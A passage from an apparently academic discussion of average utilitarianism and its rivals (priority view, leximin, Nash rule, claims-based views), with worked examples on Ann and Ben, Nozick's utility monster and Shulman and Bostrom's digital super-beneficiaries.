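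Friedman (1947), in *Lerner on the Economics of Control*, thought that the appeal to equal ignorance was not rigorous and replaced it with the statistical assumption that people's incomes are unrelated to their capacity to enjoy them. If people are grouped by capacity, this assumption means that every group has the same average income. Everyone within a group has the same utility function, so sharing the group's income equally maximises its total welfare. Doing this in every group gives everyone in society the same income. The proof shows that equality is better than any unequal distribution that is unrelated to capacity, but not whether a distribution matched to capacity would be better still.

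Both versions also assume that each person's satisfaction depends only on their own income. Meade objected that it can also depend on what others have, since a man who displays a diamond ring may make his neighbours unhappy.

Friedman's main objection concerned what would follow if people's capacities for satisfaction were no longer unknown. In his view, talk about these capacities is empty unless someone could at least in principle measure them. He imagined that someone did, and found a hundred Americans who were such efficient "pleasure machines" that maximising total satisfaction required giving each of them ten thousand times the income of the next most efficient person. He asked whether Lerner would accept that. Friedman concluded that Lerner's analysis discredits the goal of maximising satisfaction and suggests that equality is the more fundamental goal. He credited the argument largely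 to Henry Simons's 1938 book on income taxation.

Even imperfect evidence about who is more efficient can undermine the case for equal shares. If we are 60% confident that Ben is more efficient than Ann, the expected welfare from x units is 1.4√x for Ann and 1.6√x for Ben, and the best division gives her 43 units and him 57. At 90% confidence, it gives her 25 and him 75. Lerner's argument is a good reason to distrust crude guesses about who enjoys money most, and a government that paid people according to their capacity for enjoyment would face many false claims. But these are practical reasons for equality, and they get weaker as the evidence improves.

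### When people differ

Now suppose we are certain that Ann gets √x from x units and Ben gets 2√y from y units. Ann's marginal utility is 1/(2√x) and Ben's is 1/√y. These are equal when √y = 2√x, so Ben should have four times as much as Ann. With 100 units, that means 20 for her and 80 for him:

| Ann's units | Ben's units | Ann's welfare | Ben's welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
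| 20 | 80 | 4.47 | 17.89 | 11.18 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.07 | 14.14 | 10.61 |
| 80 | 20 | 8.94 | 8.94 | 8.94 |

Ben gets twice as much welfare as Ann from any given share, and he ends up with four times her welfare because he also gets a bigger share. Making them equally well off would require the reverse division, which has the lowest average in the table. Ann still keeps a fifth of the stock, because giving her last 20 units to Ben would lower her welfare by 4.47 and raise his by only 2.11.

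How much more Ben gets than Ann depends on how quickly returns diminish. If Ann's welfare were the natural logarithm of her share and Ben's were twice the natural logarithm of his, returns would diminish faster and he would get only twice as much as her, or about 67 units. In the earlier example, the best division would still be 20 and 80 if Ben also had 10 units of welfare from another source, although he would be even further ahead.

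### Sen's objection

Sen used a case like this one against utilitarianism in 1973 and returned to it in his 1979 lecture. Suppose a disabled person gets half as much utility as someone else from any income. A utilitarian dividing a fixed amount of income would then give the disabled person less. Sen points out that she would be worse off in two ways, because she gets less utility from the same income and also receives less income. Ann and Ben fit his description exactly, and by the average utilitarian's standard the best division is the one that leaves Ann with 20 units.

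Sen's objection concerns cases where a disabled person gains less from extra income, and he does not claim that disabled people generally do. Someone can have lower welfare at a given income and still have a higher marginal utility, and then utilitarians would give that person more. Suppose Ann's disability puts her welfare at −10 if she gets no support, but a given amount helps her twice as much as it helps Ben, because it pays for a wheelchair and then for adapting her home. Her welfare is 2√x − 10 and his is √y. After an even split she is at 4.14 and he is at 7.07. The average is highest when she gets 80 of the 100 units, which puts her at 7.89 and him at 4.47. Utilitarians can reasonably say that many real disabilities are more like Ann's than like the one in Sen's case, but Sen's point is that nothing in the theory guarantees this.

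If helping Ann seems more important, a utilitarian could also try to avoid the conclusion by scaling up her utility until an extra unit for her counts for more than one for Ben. Sen thinks this approach meets little resistance "mainly because it says so little". It makes utility just a record of what we have already decided is important, whereas utilitarians have traditionally thought that utility describes something about people's lives. In Sen's example, the disabled person really does gain less from each unit, by whatever ordinary standard we use to judge how well someone is doing.

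Sen had earlier proposed the Weak Equity Axiom. Matsuyama's *Equality of Capabilities and the Weak Equity Axiom* quotes a 1974 version, which says that if one person is worse off than another whenever they have the same income, the best division gives the first person at least as much income as the second. This rules out any division that gives Ann under 50 units, even if she would gain almost nothing from her share and Ben would gain a great deal. By 1979 Sen considered this strong axiom "unnecessarily demanding" for rejecting utilitarianism. To reject it, one need only think that Ann's lower welfare gives her some claim, which we should weigh against Ben's larger gain. An average utilitarian gives that claim no weight, except to break an exact tie.

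The disagreement is partly about what it means to treat people equally. Harsanyi argued that only utilitarianism avoids discriminating between equally urgent needs, and R. M. Hare argued that giving equal weight to equal interests leads to utilitarianism. If people are all alike, equal marginal utility and equal welfare coincide. Sen replies that when people differ, it is far from clear that equal concern for Ann and Ben means looking only at what the next unit would do for each of them. A utilitarian can answer that giving a unit to Ann when it would do Ben more good treats his interests as less important than hers. That answer is consistent, but someone who shares Sen's view will say that Ann also has an interest in how her whole life goes.

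### The utility monster

The philosopher Robert Nozick made a more extreme version of this objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined "utility monsters", which gain enormously more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Utilitarianism, he wrote, seems to require that we all be sacrificed in "the monster's maw". Friedman had already raised much the same problem with his hundred pleasure machines.

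A being that is merely very efficient would not have this effect. Suppose we replace Ben with a being that gets k√y utility from y units, where k is its efficiency relative to Ann's. The best division gives it k² units for each one of hers. If k is 10, it gets about 99 of the 100 units, but it never gets everything, because Ann's marginal utility rises without limit as her share approaches zero. In a large society it would be less of a threat. Among a million people like Ann, a being with a k of 2 would get four times an ordinary share, and everyone else's share would barely shrink. It would need a k of 1,000 to get half of the stock.

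Suppose instead that the monster's returns don't diminish, so it gains 1 from every unit, however many it already has. An ordinary person whose welfare from x units is √x should keep a quarter of a unit, because her welfare rises at a rate of 1 per unit at that point and more slowly beyond it. The size of the population no longer protects anyone. If a million people have 50 units each, every one of them should hand over 49.75. Each person's welfare falls from 7.07 to 0.5, while the monster's rises from zero to almost 50 million. People would be left with nothing only if the monster gained more from every unit than each of them gains from the first.

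The monster also needs an enormous capacity for welfare. If its welfare could not rise above 1,000, it would stop gaining after a thousand units, and a million people could satisfy it by giving up a thousandth of a unit each. *Negative Utility Monsters* (Chappell 2021) therefore describes the monster as converting resources into well-being more efficiently than ordinary people do, "with no upper limit".

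The average is no less vulnerable to the monster than the total is, because it divides the monster's welfare and everyone else's losses by the same number of people. In the example, average welfare rises from 7.07 to about 50, although every person except one is far worse off. Even if the sacrifice kills people, they still count in the average, because the population includes everyone who is ever born.

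### Whether to trust the intuition

Utilitarians often reply that we can't imagine such a being. The monster in the example is about seven million times as well off as an ordinary person was before it arrived. Derek Parfit argued that we can hardly imagine a life millions of times as much worth living as the best human life. The difference might have to be as great as that between our lives and those of barely conscious animals. When we try to imagine the monster, we probably picture a glutton who gets almost no benefit from its thousandth meal. If so, we are objecting to a waste of resources that the example rules out.

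This is a fair reason not to place much weight on our reaction to the monster, but it doesn't help with milder cases. We can easily imagine that Ben gets twice as much as Ann out of the same income, and the theory already requires giving him four times her share. With square-root functions, Friedman's distribution of income requires people who are a hundred times as efficient as everyone else, which is strange but far less than seven million. The objection to these cases is that a large gain for someone already well off doesn't justify the losses of someone badly off, and we can understand that without imagining the gain in detail.

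Chappell also tries to undermine the intuition by asking us to consider a monster that starts in massive suffering. He argues that many people's intuitions will then reverse. Suppose the monster's welfare is −50 million and each unit relieves its suffering by 1. Asking everyone to give up most of what they have now seems much more reasonable, although the gains and losses are the same as before. If so, our objection can't just be that one individual's huge gain outweighs many people's smaller losses.

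That counts in favour of adding up welfare, but it helps average utilitarianism only a little. In *Num Nums* (2021), a blog post announcing his paper, Chappell suggests that our differing reactions may come from the priority view, which average utilitarians reject. They must treat the blissful monster and the suffering one alike, so they still have to explain away our reluctance to feed the blissful one. Perhaps we find it hard to believe that someone already so well off could still gain so much.

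### Digital minds as real cases

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that beings like Nozick's monster may one day exist. They assume that an AI with the right design could be conscious, and that its interests could count as much as a human's. They prefer the term "super-beneficiary" to "utility monster", and define it as a being superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources.

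Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could avoid some of the causes of diminishing returns. Human pleasure depends on hunger and libido, and boredom and tolerance reduce the delight we get from repeating an experience. A designer might leave these limits out of a digital mind. With enough hardware, a digital mind might also think thousands of times as fast as a human, and so fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. Shulman and Bostrom expect the return on extra hardware to be close to linear at low speeds, which is roughly the constant return that the utility monster needed, and they expect costs to rise only near the limits of technology.

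Its pleasures might also be more intense than ours. Shulman and Bostrom offer an evolutionary reason to think that human pleasure falls short of what is possible. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose all its chances of reproducing, but no single meal or mating can raise those chances nearly as much. Selection for extreme pain was therefore stronger than selection for extreme pleasure. Engineers might be able to build minds whose pleasures are as intense as the worst human torments.

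Whether any of this would create a monster depends partly on how we measure welfare. If welfare consists in satisfying preferences, a digital mind with superhumanly strong preferences would be a super-beneficiary. But von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities have no common unit. If we create one by scaling everyone's utilities from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best, no individual can gain more than 1 from anything. Shulman and Bostrom grant that methods like this, which aim to give everyone an equal say, mostly rule out this kind of super-beneficiary. They object that such methods could give a digital thermostat the same weight as a psychologically complex mind.

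The first path on their list is reproduction, because software is easy to copy and digital minds could soon outnumber humans. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises them for apparently conflating the claim that one digital mind could outweigh a human with the claim that a great many together could. The distinction matters when the number of individuals is fixed. If a billion digital minds already exist and each gains from resources exactly as a human does, each should get the same share as a human. Humans as a group would then have a small part of the stock even though no individual was a utility monster.

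If super-beneficiaries existed, Shulman and Bostrom write, a simple utilitarian would conclude that we ought to transfer all resources to them and let humanity perish once we are no longer useful. They instead propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. A total utilitarian would consider this about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might find it more than 90% as good as keeping everything, because an economy with digital minds could be so much richer that even 0.01% of it would be a vast amount.

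They also argue that people who reject utilitarianism face a version of the problem. Suppose a government pays everyone a basic income and tries to benefit all recipients equally. If the money that keeps a human alive for a day would keep a digital mind alive for a year, a policy of helping those who would benefit most favours the digital mind.

*Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), an essay criticising utilitarianism's influence in AI companies, objects that reserving a small share of resources for humans still reveals utilitarians' priorities, because they would almost certainly choose AIs over humans if they had to choose. It concedes that there is no conclusive proof that AIs are sentient, and it directs the objection only at total utilitarianism. But when the population of humans and super-beneficiaries is fixed, the objection also applies to average utilitarianism.

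Whether an average utilitarian would leave humans even 0.01% of a fixed stock depends on the utility functions. Suppose Ann gets √x from x units and a digital mind gets 100√y from y units. The average is then highest when Ann gets almost exactly 0.01% of the stock, so no compromise is needed to leave her that much. If the digital mind's returns never diminish and it gains more from every unit than Ann gains from her first, the average is highest when she gets nothing.

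## Rival views on setting one person's gain against another's loss

When an average utilitarian gives Ben 80 of the 100 units because he benefits more from them, Ann keeps 20 and gets nothing in return. Rawls and Nozick objected that this kind of reasoning treats separate people as if they were parts of one person. Other critics agree that we must sometimes set one person's gain against another's loss, but think averaging is the wrong way to do it.

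### Treating many people as one

Someone who visits the dentist accepts pain now to avoid worse pain later, which seems reasonable. Rawls thought that people arrive at utilitarianism most naturally by applying this principle to a whole society, so that Ben's larger gain can justify Ann's loss just as a larger gain tomorrow can justify a loss today. They imagine an impartial spectator who feels everyone's desires as if they were her own and tries to satisfy them as fully as possible. This spectator treats Ann's and Ben's desires as belonging to one person, so dividing things between them is just a matter of efficient administration. Rawls concluded that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

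Nozick made a similar argument in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He argued that there are only individual people, each with one life to live, and that a person we use for the benefit of others gets no larger good in return. He thought people overlook this when they talk about sacrifices for the good of society, as if society were a being that gives something up and gets something better. He inferred that morality includes side constraints, which are rules against using people in certain ways even when doing so would have better results.

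An average utilitarian could accept side constraints as limits on what we may do. But Nozick also denied that the good of some people can ever morally outweigh a loss to someone else. If he was right, the fact that Ben gains more than Ann loses doesn't make an outcome better. Nagel (1981), in *Libertarianism Without Foundations*, answered that weighing people's gains and losses doesn't require "the silly idea of a social entity". We only need to believe, as most people do, that it is better for ten people to receive a benefit than for one to, and better for one person to benefit greatly than for another to benefit slightly.

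Nozick objects partly because nobody compensates Ann. Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, reply that Ben is also a separate person with only one life. If we leave the units with Ann, nobody compensates him for what he could have gained. They think the demand for compensation gives each person a veto over every trade-off that goes against her, which only an egoist should accept. They also quote Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who point out that anyone who supports taxing the rich to help people in need already accepts that we may sometimes make one person worse off to benefit another. This is a problem for Rawls, whose own principles often require uncompensated sacrifices from the wealthy. Nozick opposed redistributive taxation, so he can accept that his objection rules it out, but few people who worry about Ann will want to oppose such taxation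 too.

Another version of the charge is that utilitarians treat people as replaceable. Chappell and Meissner imagine Connie, who has enough antivenom for only one of two poison victims. She sees that total welfare will be the same whichever she saves, and feels as indifferent as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Her attitude is wrong, but they argue that her utilitarianism isn't the cause. A utilitarian can hold that each victim's welfare is a distinct good and that the two goods are equally important. She should then feel torn between them and regret the loss of whichever person she doesn't save. Similarly, an art lover might use one painting to smother a fire that threatens five others and still regret losing that particular painting.

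This reply explains how a utilitarian should feel about a conflict, but it doesn't change how she ranks the outcomes. She still counts (20, 0) and (10, 10) as equally good, however sorry she is for Ben.

Rawls directed his charge at the total view. He thought the average view had a different source, and he described it as the ethic of a single rational individual who has no aversion to risk and tries to maximise her own prospects. That fits the chooser in Harsanyi's argument, who takes a chance on which life will be hers without merging anyone's life with anyone else's. The difference doesn't help Ann, though, because both views leave her with 20 units.

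Rawls also considered someone who knows she will split into every member of a society, each with their own experiences and memories. She isn't gambling, since she will become everyone. He admitted it's unclear what she would choose, but thought she would no longer find the total view the natural choice. That seems right but limited. If she will become both Ann and Ben, she might want their combined welfare to be as high as possible, or she might be mainly concerned about becoming Ann.

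### Other ways to divide the 100 units

Derek Parfit gave the priority view its name. On this view, the value of an outcome is a sum

V = g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ)

in which g is an increasing, strictly concave function, meaning that it rises more slowly as welfare increases. This goes further than diminishing marginal utility, because an extra unit of welfare itself, and not just of a resource, adds less when it goes to someone who already has a lot. The view doesn't imply that equality is good in itself. If we made Ben worse off without benefiting Ann, the two would be more equal, but V would fall.

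In the earlier example, Ann gets √x units of welfare from x units of a resource, Ben gets 2√y from y units, and there are 100 units to divide. If g is the square root, we should maximise x^¼ + √2 × y^¼. The sum is highest when Ben has 2^⅔ (about 1.59) times as much as Ann, which gives her 39 units and him 61. Compared with the split that maximises average welfare, this one moves 19 units to Ann, who benefits less from them, and lowers the average by only 0.24, from 11.18 to 10.94.

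The choice of the square root was arbitrary, because the priority view doesn't determine which function to use. If g(w) = −1/w, which gives much more priority to the worse off, Ann gets 61 units and Ben gets 39, and the average falls to 10.13. Unlike average utilitarianism, the priority view also needs a meaningful zero for welfare. With g as the square root, (10, 10) scores 6.32 and (20, 0) scores 4.47. If we add 100 to everyone's welfare, the scores become 20.98 and 20.95, so the priority for Ben almost disappears.

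Leximin gives absolute priority to the worst off. The better of two outcomes is the one whose worst-off person has higher welfare. If the worst off are tied, we compare the second worst off, and so on. The rule is closely related to Rawls's maximin. Thomas Nagel defended a policy of this kind by arguing that when conflicting interests leave no result acceptable to everyone, we can at least choose the one least unacceptable to the person who finds it hardest to accept.

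For Ann and Ben, leximin requires equal welfare, so Ann gets 80 units and Ben gets 20. Each then has a welfare of 8.94, which is 2.24 below the highest possible average. The last unit that Ann receives adds about 0.06 to her welfare and takes about 0.22 from Ben's. An advantage of leximin is that it only requires comparing welfare levels, so we have to know whether Ann is worse off than Ben, but not by how much.

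Under maximin, a tiny benefit to the worst-off person outweighs any loss to people who are better off. Chappell and Meissner object that, taken literally, maximin would require us to give a lollipop to the most miserable person on Earth rather than prevent a nuclear war that would start after that person's death. Leximin has the same implication, because other people's welfare matters only when the worst off fare equally well under both options.

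The mathematician John Nash proposed the Nash rule in 1950 as a solution to bargaining between two people. The rule is to maximise the product of their gains, measured from what each would have if they failed to agree. If both would have nothing, the product for Ann and Ben is √x × 2√y, or 2√(xy), which is highest when each has 50 units. Average welfare is then 10.61, which is 0.57 below its maximum.

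Ben gets twice as much welfare from any given share, but this makes no difference to the Nash rule, because doubling his utility doubles the product for every division and leaves their order the same. The rule therefore works even if nobody can compare Ann's gains with Ben's, which would solve one of the average utilitarian's hardest problems. But it also ignores the comparison when we can make it. The result also depends on what people would have without an agreement. If Ben would keep 36 of the units and Ann would have none after failed negotiations, the product of their gains is highest when Ben gets 76 and Ann gets 24. The rule may sensibly predict how two people would bargain, but as a moral principle it rewards whoever started in the stronger position.

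Here are the four divisions, with gains measured from zero:

| Rule | Ann's units | Ben's units | Ann's welfare | Ben's welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average utilitarianism | 20 | 80 | 4.47 | 17.89 | 11.18 |
| Priority view (square root) | 39 | 61 | 6.22 | 15.67 | 10.94 |
| Nash rule | 50 | 50 | 7.07 | 14.14 | 10.61 |
| Leximin | 80 | 20 | 8.94 | 8.94 | 8.94 |

If gains start from zero, the Nash rule is equivalent to a version of the priority view, because the division with the highest product also has the highest sum of logarithms. As g becomes more concave, the priority view's division gets closer to leximin's.

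Average utilitarianism is neutral about a pure transfer that turns (10, 10) into (20, 0), since the average stays the same, but all three rivals rank (10, 10) higher. We saw this already for the priority view. Leximin ranks it higher because the worst-off person has 10 rather than 0, and the Nash rule does because the product is 100 rather than 0. All three are neutral about a transfer that makes Ann and Ben trade places, so that (20, 0) becomes (0, 20), although the Nash rule is neutral only if both start from the same baseline.

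Suppose Ben's welfare will fall from 10 to 1. The more strongly a rule protects him, the higher Ann's welfare must rise to make up for his loss. Under average utilitarianism, anything above 19 is enough. The priority view with a square root requires about 28, the Nash rule requires more than 100, and under leximin no gain to Ann would be enough. Most people probably want an answer between those of average utilitarianism and leximin, which is a reason to take the priority view seriously despite its arbitrariness.

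### Tossing a coin

Suppose Ann and Ben both need a good that we can't divide, and it is worth 1 to whoever gets it. We could give it to Ann or toss a coin. The average will be 0.5 either way, so an average utilitarian considers the two options equally good. Peter Diamond used this case in 1967 to attack Harsanyi's theorem. If giving the good to Ann is exactly as good as giving it to Ben, then the independence axiom implies that tossing a coin is exactly as good as giving it to Ann for certain. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gave Ben "a fair shake". He accepted the axiom for an individual, who can reasonably care only about final results, but thought that society also has an interest in how it makes its choices.

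The priority view and leximin don't capture Diamond's judgement if we use them to rank outcomes. One person ends up with 1 and the other with 0 whether or not we toss a coin, and both views rank these outcomes equally whichever person gets the 1. The priority view favours the toss if we apply it to people's expected welfare instead. The toss gives each person an expected 0.5, and the square roots of these add up to 1.41, while giving the good to Ann scores 1.

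But suppose Ann wins the toss. If we give her the good, the expected values are 1 and 0 again, which scores less than another toss. By the same reasoning we should toss again, and keep tossing whenever somebody wins. The economist Mark Machina told a story about this problem, in which a mother tosses a coin to decide which of her two children will get a treat, and the losing child uses the mother's own preferences to argue for another toss. Her obvious answer is that the child has already had a chance. To give that answer, she has to let past chances affect what is best now, so it isn't enough to look at everyone's current prospects.

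Harsanyi defended the axiom in a 1975 paper. He thought that welfare economists have no "special exemption from Bayesian rationality", and that people who decide on behalf of others should meet higher standards of rationality than people who decide for themselves. A utilitarian can also explain why lotteries are often a good idea, since they prevent favouritism, reduce resentment, and save people from competing to show who is more deserving. These effects all change someone's welfare, so the average already includes them. This explains many real lotteries, but Diamond's case is meant to exclude such effects, and many people still prefer the coin toss.

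In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome answered that Diamond had described the outcomes incorrectly. If Ben loses a fair toss, he only misses out on the good, but if we simply hand it to Ann, we also treat him unfairly, which Broome counted as a harm to Ben. Suppose the unfairness lowers Ben's welfare by 0.2. Giving the good directly to Ann then leads to (1, −0.2), with an average of 0.4, while the toss leads to (1, 0) or (0, 1), with an average of 0.5. The toss is better, and we can prefer it without giving up the independence axiom. If Ann wins, there is no reason to toss again, because Ben has had his chance and it's no longer unfair to give her the good.

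This is the most useful reply for average utilitarians, but it restricts what they can say about welfare. If Ben never finds out that we skipped the toss, his experiences are the same as if he had lost it, so someone who thinks welfare consists only of pleasant experiences can't say he is worse off. The reply could also make the axiom empty, because we could defend almost any preference by adding a further harm to the description of an outcome. Broome tried to prevent this by distinguishing outcomes only when they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The axiom then depends on a prior judgement about whether fairness matters, so it can't settle the dispute with Diamond.

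### The daily balloon

In Diamond's case, fairness is needed only to break a tie. The balloon example from *Average utilitarianism must be correct?* is harder for a utilitarian because sharing reduces total welfare. If each balloon is worth 1.1 to Veronica and 1 to Betty, taking turns produces an average of 1.05 units of welfare a day, compared with 1.1 if Veronica gets every balloon.

One commenter on the post replied that he could prefer a world in which Veronica gets more balloons than Betty, but not all of them, and draw up a schedule to bring it about. He saw no conflict between this and maximising expected utility. Another commenter agreed that he would be maximising a utility function, but pointed out that it wasn't the sum or average of Betty's and Veronica's utilities. Both were right, because someone who maximises expected utility can value sharing as a feature of outcomes, while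 an average utilitarian can do so only if sharing improves somebody's welfare.

Over 21 days, average utilitarianism gives every balloon to Veronica. If we consider only the welfare that comes from balloons, leximin gives 10 to Veronica and 11 to Betty, so that each gets 11 units of welfare. The priority view, using the square root of each person's welfare, gives Veronica 11 balloons and Betty 10. Under the Nash rule, one of them gets 11 and the other gets 10, and it doesn't matter which.

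The priority view, however, is usually about how well people's whole lives go. If each woman has 100 units of welfare from the rest of her life, a few balloons hardly affect how well off she is, and on the priority view 20 of them go to Veronica and 1 to Betty. Anyone who finds it unfair for Veronica to get them all will probably not think that one balloon in three weeks makes it fair. So the objection seems to be that Betty gets almost nothing despite having nearly as good a claim to the balloons as Veronica. It can't be that Betty is badly off. A utilitarian can say that this feeling comes from ordinary life, where someone in Betty's position would remember and mind. That explanation is plausible, since the example removes her memory, and losing 5% of the benefit for no gain in anyone's welfare needs some defence.

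### Claims and numbers

The views so far all rank outcomes by everyone's welfare. Some philosophers instead compare one person's claim with another's, and are reluctant to add up the claims on one side. John Taurek took the most radical position in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). He imagined having a drug that would save either one person, David, who needs all of it, or five others who need a fifth each. Taurek would toss a coin to give all six an equal chance of survival.

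If survival is worth 60 to each of them, saving the five produces an average of 50 and saving David produces an average of 10. A coin toss has an expected average of 30, so an average utilitarian would save the five without tossing. Taurek replied that none of the five would lose more than David would, and nobody experiences the loss of five lives. He didn't think people have an objective value that we can add up, as we might when saving objects from a fire.

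T. M. Scanlon also objected to adding up different people's gains and losses, but he didn't conclude that numbers never matter. In his best-known example, Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station, and we can spare him an hour of severe pain only by interrupting a football match that a great many people are enjoying. Scanlon held that whether a moral principle is justifiable depends on individuals' reasons for objecting to it. No viewer has nearly as strong an objection as Jones has to an hour of severe pain, so we should help him however many viewers there are.

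Suppose that the pain would cost Jones 1,000 units of welfare and that the match adds 0.01 to each viewer's. Average utilitarians would leave him in pain if there were more than 100,000 viewers. Supporters of the priority view would too, but only for a larger audience. If they count each unit of Jones's welfare 50 times as heavily because he is so much worse off, there would have to be more than 5 million viewers.

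Parfit nevertheless thought that the priority view better explains why we should help Jones. To distinguish it from Scanlon's explanation, we need a case in which the people with smaller claims are also worse off. Chappell and Meissner suggest a choice between giving a million children with cancer five more years of life each and giving one adult fifty more years. It would clearly be better to help the children, but if we looked only for the strongest individual claim, we might have to help the adult. This is a good objection to refusing ever to add up claims. It's less effective against someone who excludes only trivial claims, since five more years of life isn't trivial.

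Parfit's argument about minutes concerns trivial benefits. Suppose we think we ought to give one person an extra year of life rather than give any number of people an extra minute each. A year is about half a million minutes. In a community of just over a million people, suppose we choose, for each person in turn, between giving that person a year and giving everyone a minute. Always choosing the year gives each person one extra year, while always choosing the minutes gives each person over a million minutes, or about two years. The principle of favoring the year, which seems to protect people from large losses, therefore leaves everyone about a year worse off.

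A critic can answer that making one of these choices is very different from making the whole series. Over the series, nobody has a complaint about choosing the minutes, because everybody ends up with an extra two years. In a single choice, one person loses a year and nobody gets more than a minute in return. Chappell and Meissner reply that the expected value of giving everyone a minute is the same whether we do it once or a million times, so if the minutes are better over the series, they must also be better in each choice. Scanlon would have good reason to reject that premise, because for him the strength of someone's objection to a choice depends on what she loses overall, after counting whatever the other choices give her.

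Chappell and Meissner also argue that we shouldn't trust our intuitions about very large numbers. We react in much the same way to a million viewers as to a billion, although a billion get a thousand times as much enjoyment. This is a reason to be cautious about Scanlon's phrase "however many". But it hardly explains why many people would still want to interrupt the match if there were 100,000 viewers, enough to fill a stadium or two.

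Alex Voorhoeve tried to find a middle way in a 2014 paper, *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* On his view, a person's claim is stronger the more she stands to gain and the worse off she would otherwise be. He thinks we should add up only the relevant claims, those strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. To decide whether a claim is relevant, he considers whether a person may put her own claim of that strength ahead of a stranger's stronger one. Since you may save your own legs rather than a stranger's life, enough people who would lose their legs can outweigh one who would die. But no number of headaches can outweigh a death, because you may not cure your own headache rather than save a stranger's life.

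This matches what most people think about Jones and about the children with cancer, but it has an awkward consequence. Suppose that a claim is relevant if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest competing claim, and that we can help only one of these groups:

- one person with a claim of 100
- 20 people with claims of 10 each
- 300 people with claims of 1 each

In a choice between the one and the 20, the 20 people's claims of 10 each are relevant and add up to 200, so we should help the 20. In a choice between the 20 and the 300, the 300 people's claims of 1 each are relevant and add up to 300, so we should help the 300. But in a choice between the 300 and the one, the claims of 1 are too weak to count, so we should help the one. So whichever group we help, we should have preferred to help another.

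Suppose we can help one person with a claim of 100, 20 people with claims of 10 each, or 300 people with claims of 1 each. On Voorhoeve's view, the claims of 1 are irrelevant because someone has a claim of 100, and we should help the 20. If it then turns out that we can't help the one person, we should switch to the 300, although nothing has changed for the 20 or the 300. Voorhoeve accepted that the right choice between two options can depend on what else is available. An average utilitarian avoids this, because sums of 300, 200 and 100 stay in the same order whatever the alternatives.

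### Reaching utilitarian verdicts without adding up

Taurek and Scanlon object to justifying a choice by comparing sums of different people's welfare. Gustafsson (2021), in *Utilitarianism without Moral Aggregation*, argues that a utilitarian doesn't need to compare sums. He starts from an argument that Frances Kamm and others have used to show that numbers matter. Saving Ann alone is as good as saving Ben alone. Saving both Ben and Cat is better than saving Ben alone, because it is better for Cat and worse for nobody. So saving Ben and Cat is better than saving Ann alone. We compared Ann with Ben, and Cat's position in one outcome with her position in another, but we never compared two people's combined welfare with Ann's.

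This argument works only if all the benefits are the same size. To deal with other cases, Gustafsson adds a principle about what each person stands to gain or lose. Suppose that everyone would gain or lose exactly as much in choosing one outcome over another as they would in choosing a third over a fourth. Then if the third and fourth are equally good, so are the first two. He calls this "Supervenience on Individual Stakes", but "the stakes principle" is easier to remember. Here is how it helps to show that a benefit of 3 for each of two people is better than a benefit of 4 for one:

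| Outcome | Ann | Ben | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| R | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| S | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| T | 0 | 3 | 3 |

1. R and S are equally good, because they differ only in that Ann and Ben have swapped places.
2. Choosing P over Q gives Ann 2 more and Ben 2 less. So does choosing R over S. By the stakes principle, P and Q are equally good.
3. Q and S are equally good, because Ann and Cat have swapped places.
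4. T is better than S, because it is better for Ben and for Cat and no worse for Ann.
5. Therefore T is better than P.

Gustafsson proves that this method always works. If the same people exist in every outcome, and there are at least two but finitely many of them, his premises imply that one outcome is at least as good as another exactly when its total welfare, and therefore its average welfare, is at least as great. The premises are that swapping two people's places makes an outcome neither better nor worse, that an outcome is better if it is better for everyone, the stakes principle, and transitivity. Unlike Harsanyi's theorem, the proof doesn't involve risk, and it doesn't assume in advance that we can rank every pair of outcomes. But it assumes that every possible distribution of welfare is available for comparison, and the premise about swapping requires us to compare people's levels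 of welfare.

One might suspect that the argument still relies implicitly on adding up welfare, since someone who follows its premises will make the same choices as someone who adds up welfare. Gustafsson replies that this objection would count against every theory, because some convoluted sum can always reproduce a theory's ranking. Critics such as Taurek objected to the justification for helping the larger group, and Gustafsson's argument offers a different one.

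Critics can therefore only dispute the premises. Taurek has to reject part of even the simple argument about Ann, Ben and Cat. He could say that saving Ann and saving Ben are incomparable rather than equally good. Gustafsson concedes that this would be just as impartial, because it doesn't favour either of them. But Taurek could then no longer say that saving one person is as good as saving another, which was the most natural reason for tossing a coin.

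Advocates of the priority view, leximin and the Nash rule should reject the stakes principle. If the priority view adds up the square roots of each person's welfare, it gives P a value of 2 and Q a value of 2.83, but it gives R and S the same value. Ann and Ben gain and lose the same amounts in each pair, but choosing P over Q leaves them further apart, while choosing R over S only changes which of them is ahead. Gustafsson admits that the stakes principle is controversial because it reflects utilitarians' indifference to inequality. His argument therefore gives egalitarians no new reason to become utilitarians.

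A critic who cares only about individual gains and losses has to give up transitivity instead. Gustafsson mentions a principle of Parfit's on which the best outcome is the one in which the greatest loser loses least. It satisfies the stakes principle without adding up people's losses. It ranks P above T, because Ann would lose 4 if we chose T, while Ben and Cat would each lose only 3 if we chose P. But it also ranks P equal to Q, Q equal to S, and T above S, so its judgements can't all fit into one consistent ranking. Voorhoeve's view has the same problem, as the example with three groups showed.

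We can apply the argument to Jones by moving his welfare to the viewers in small amounts. Taking 0.01 units from him and giving it to one viewer is a pure transfer, which Gustafsson's premises imply makes things neither better nor worse. After 100,000 such transfers to different viewers, Jones has lost 1,000 units and is in severe pain for an hour, though each step involved comparing him with only one other person. Anyone who thinks the final outcome is worse has to say that some of the steps made things worse, or give up transitivity and say that many neutral steps can add up to a change for the worse. On the priority view, steps can make things worse because each further loss matters more as Jones becomes worse off. That seems a better answer than giving up transitivity, but it means accepting that the gains to a large enough audience could outweigh his pain.

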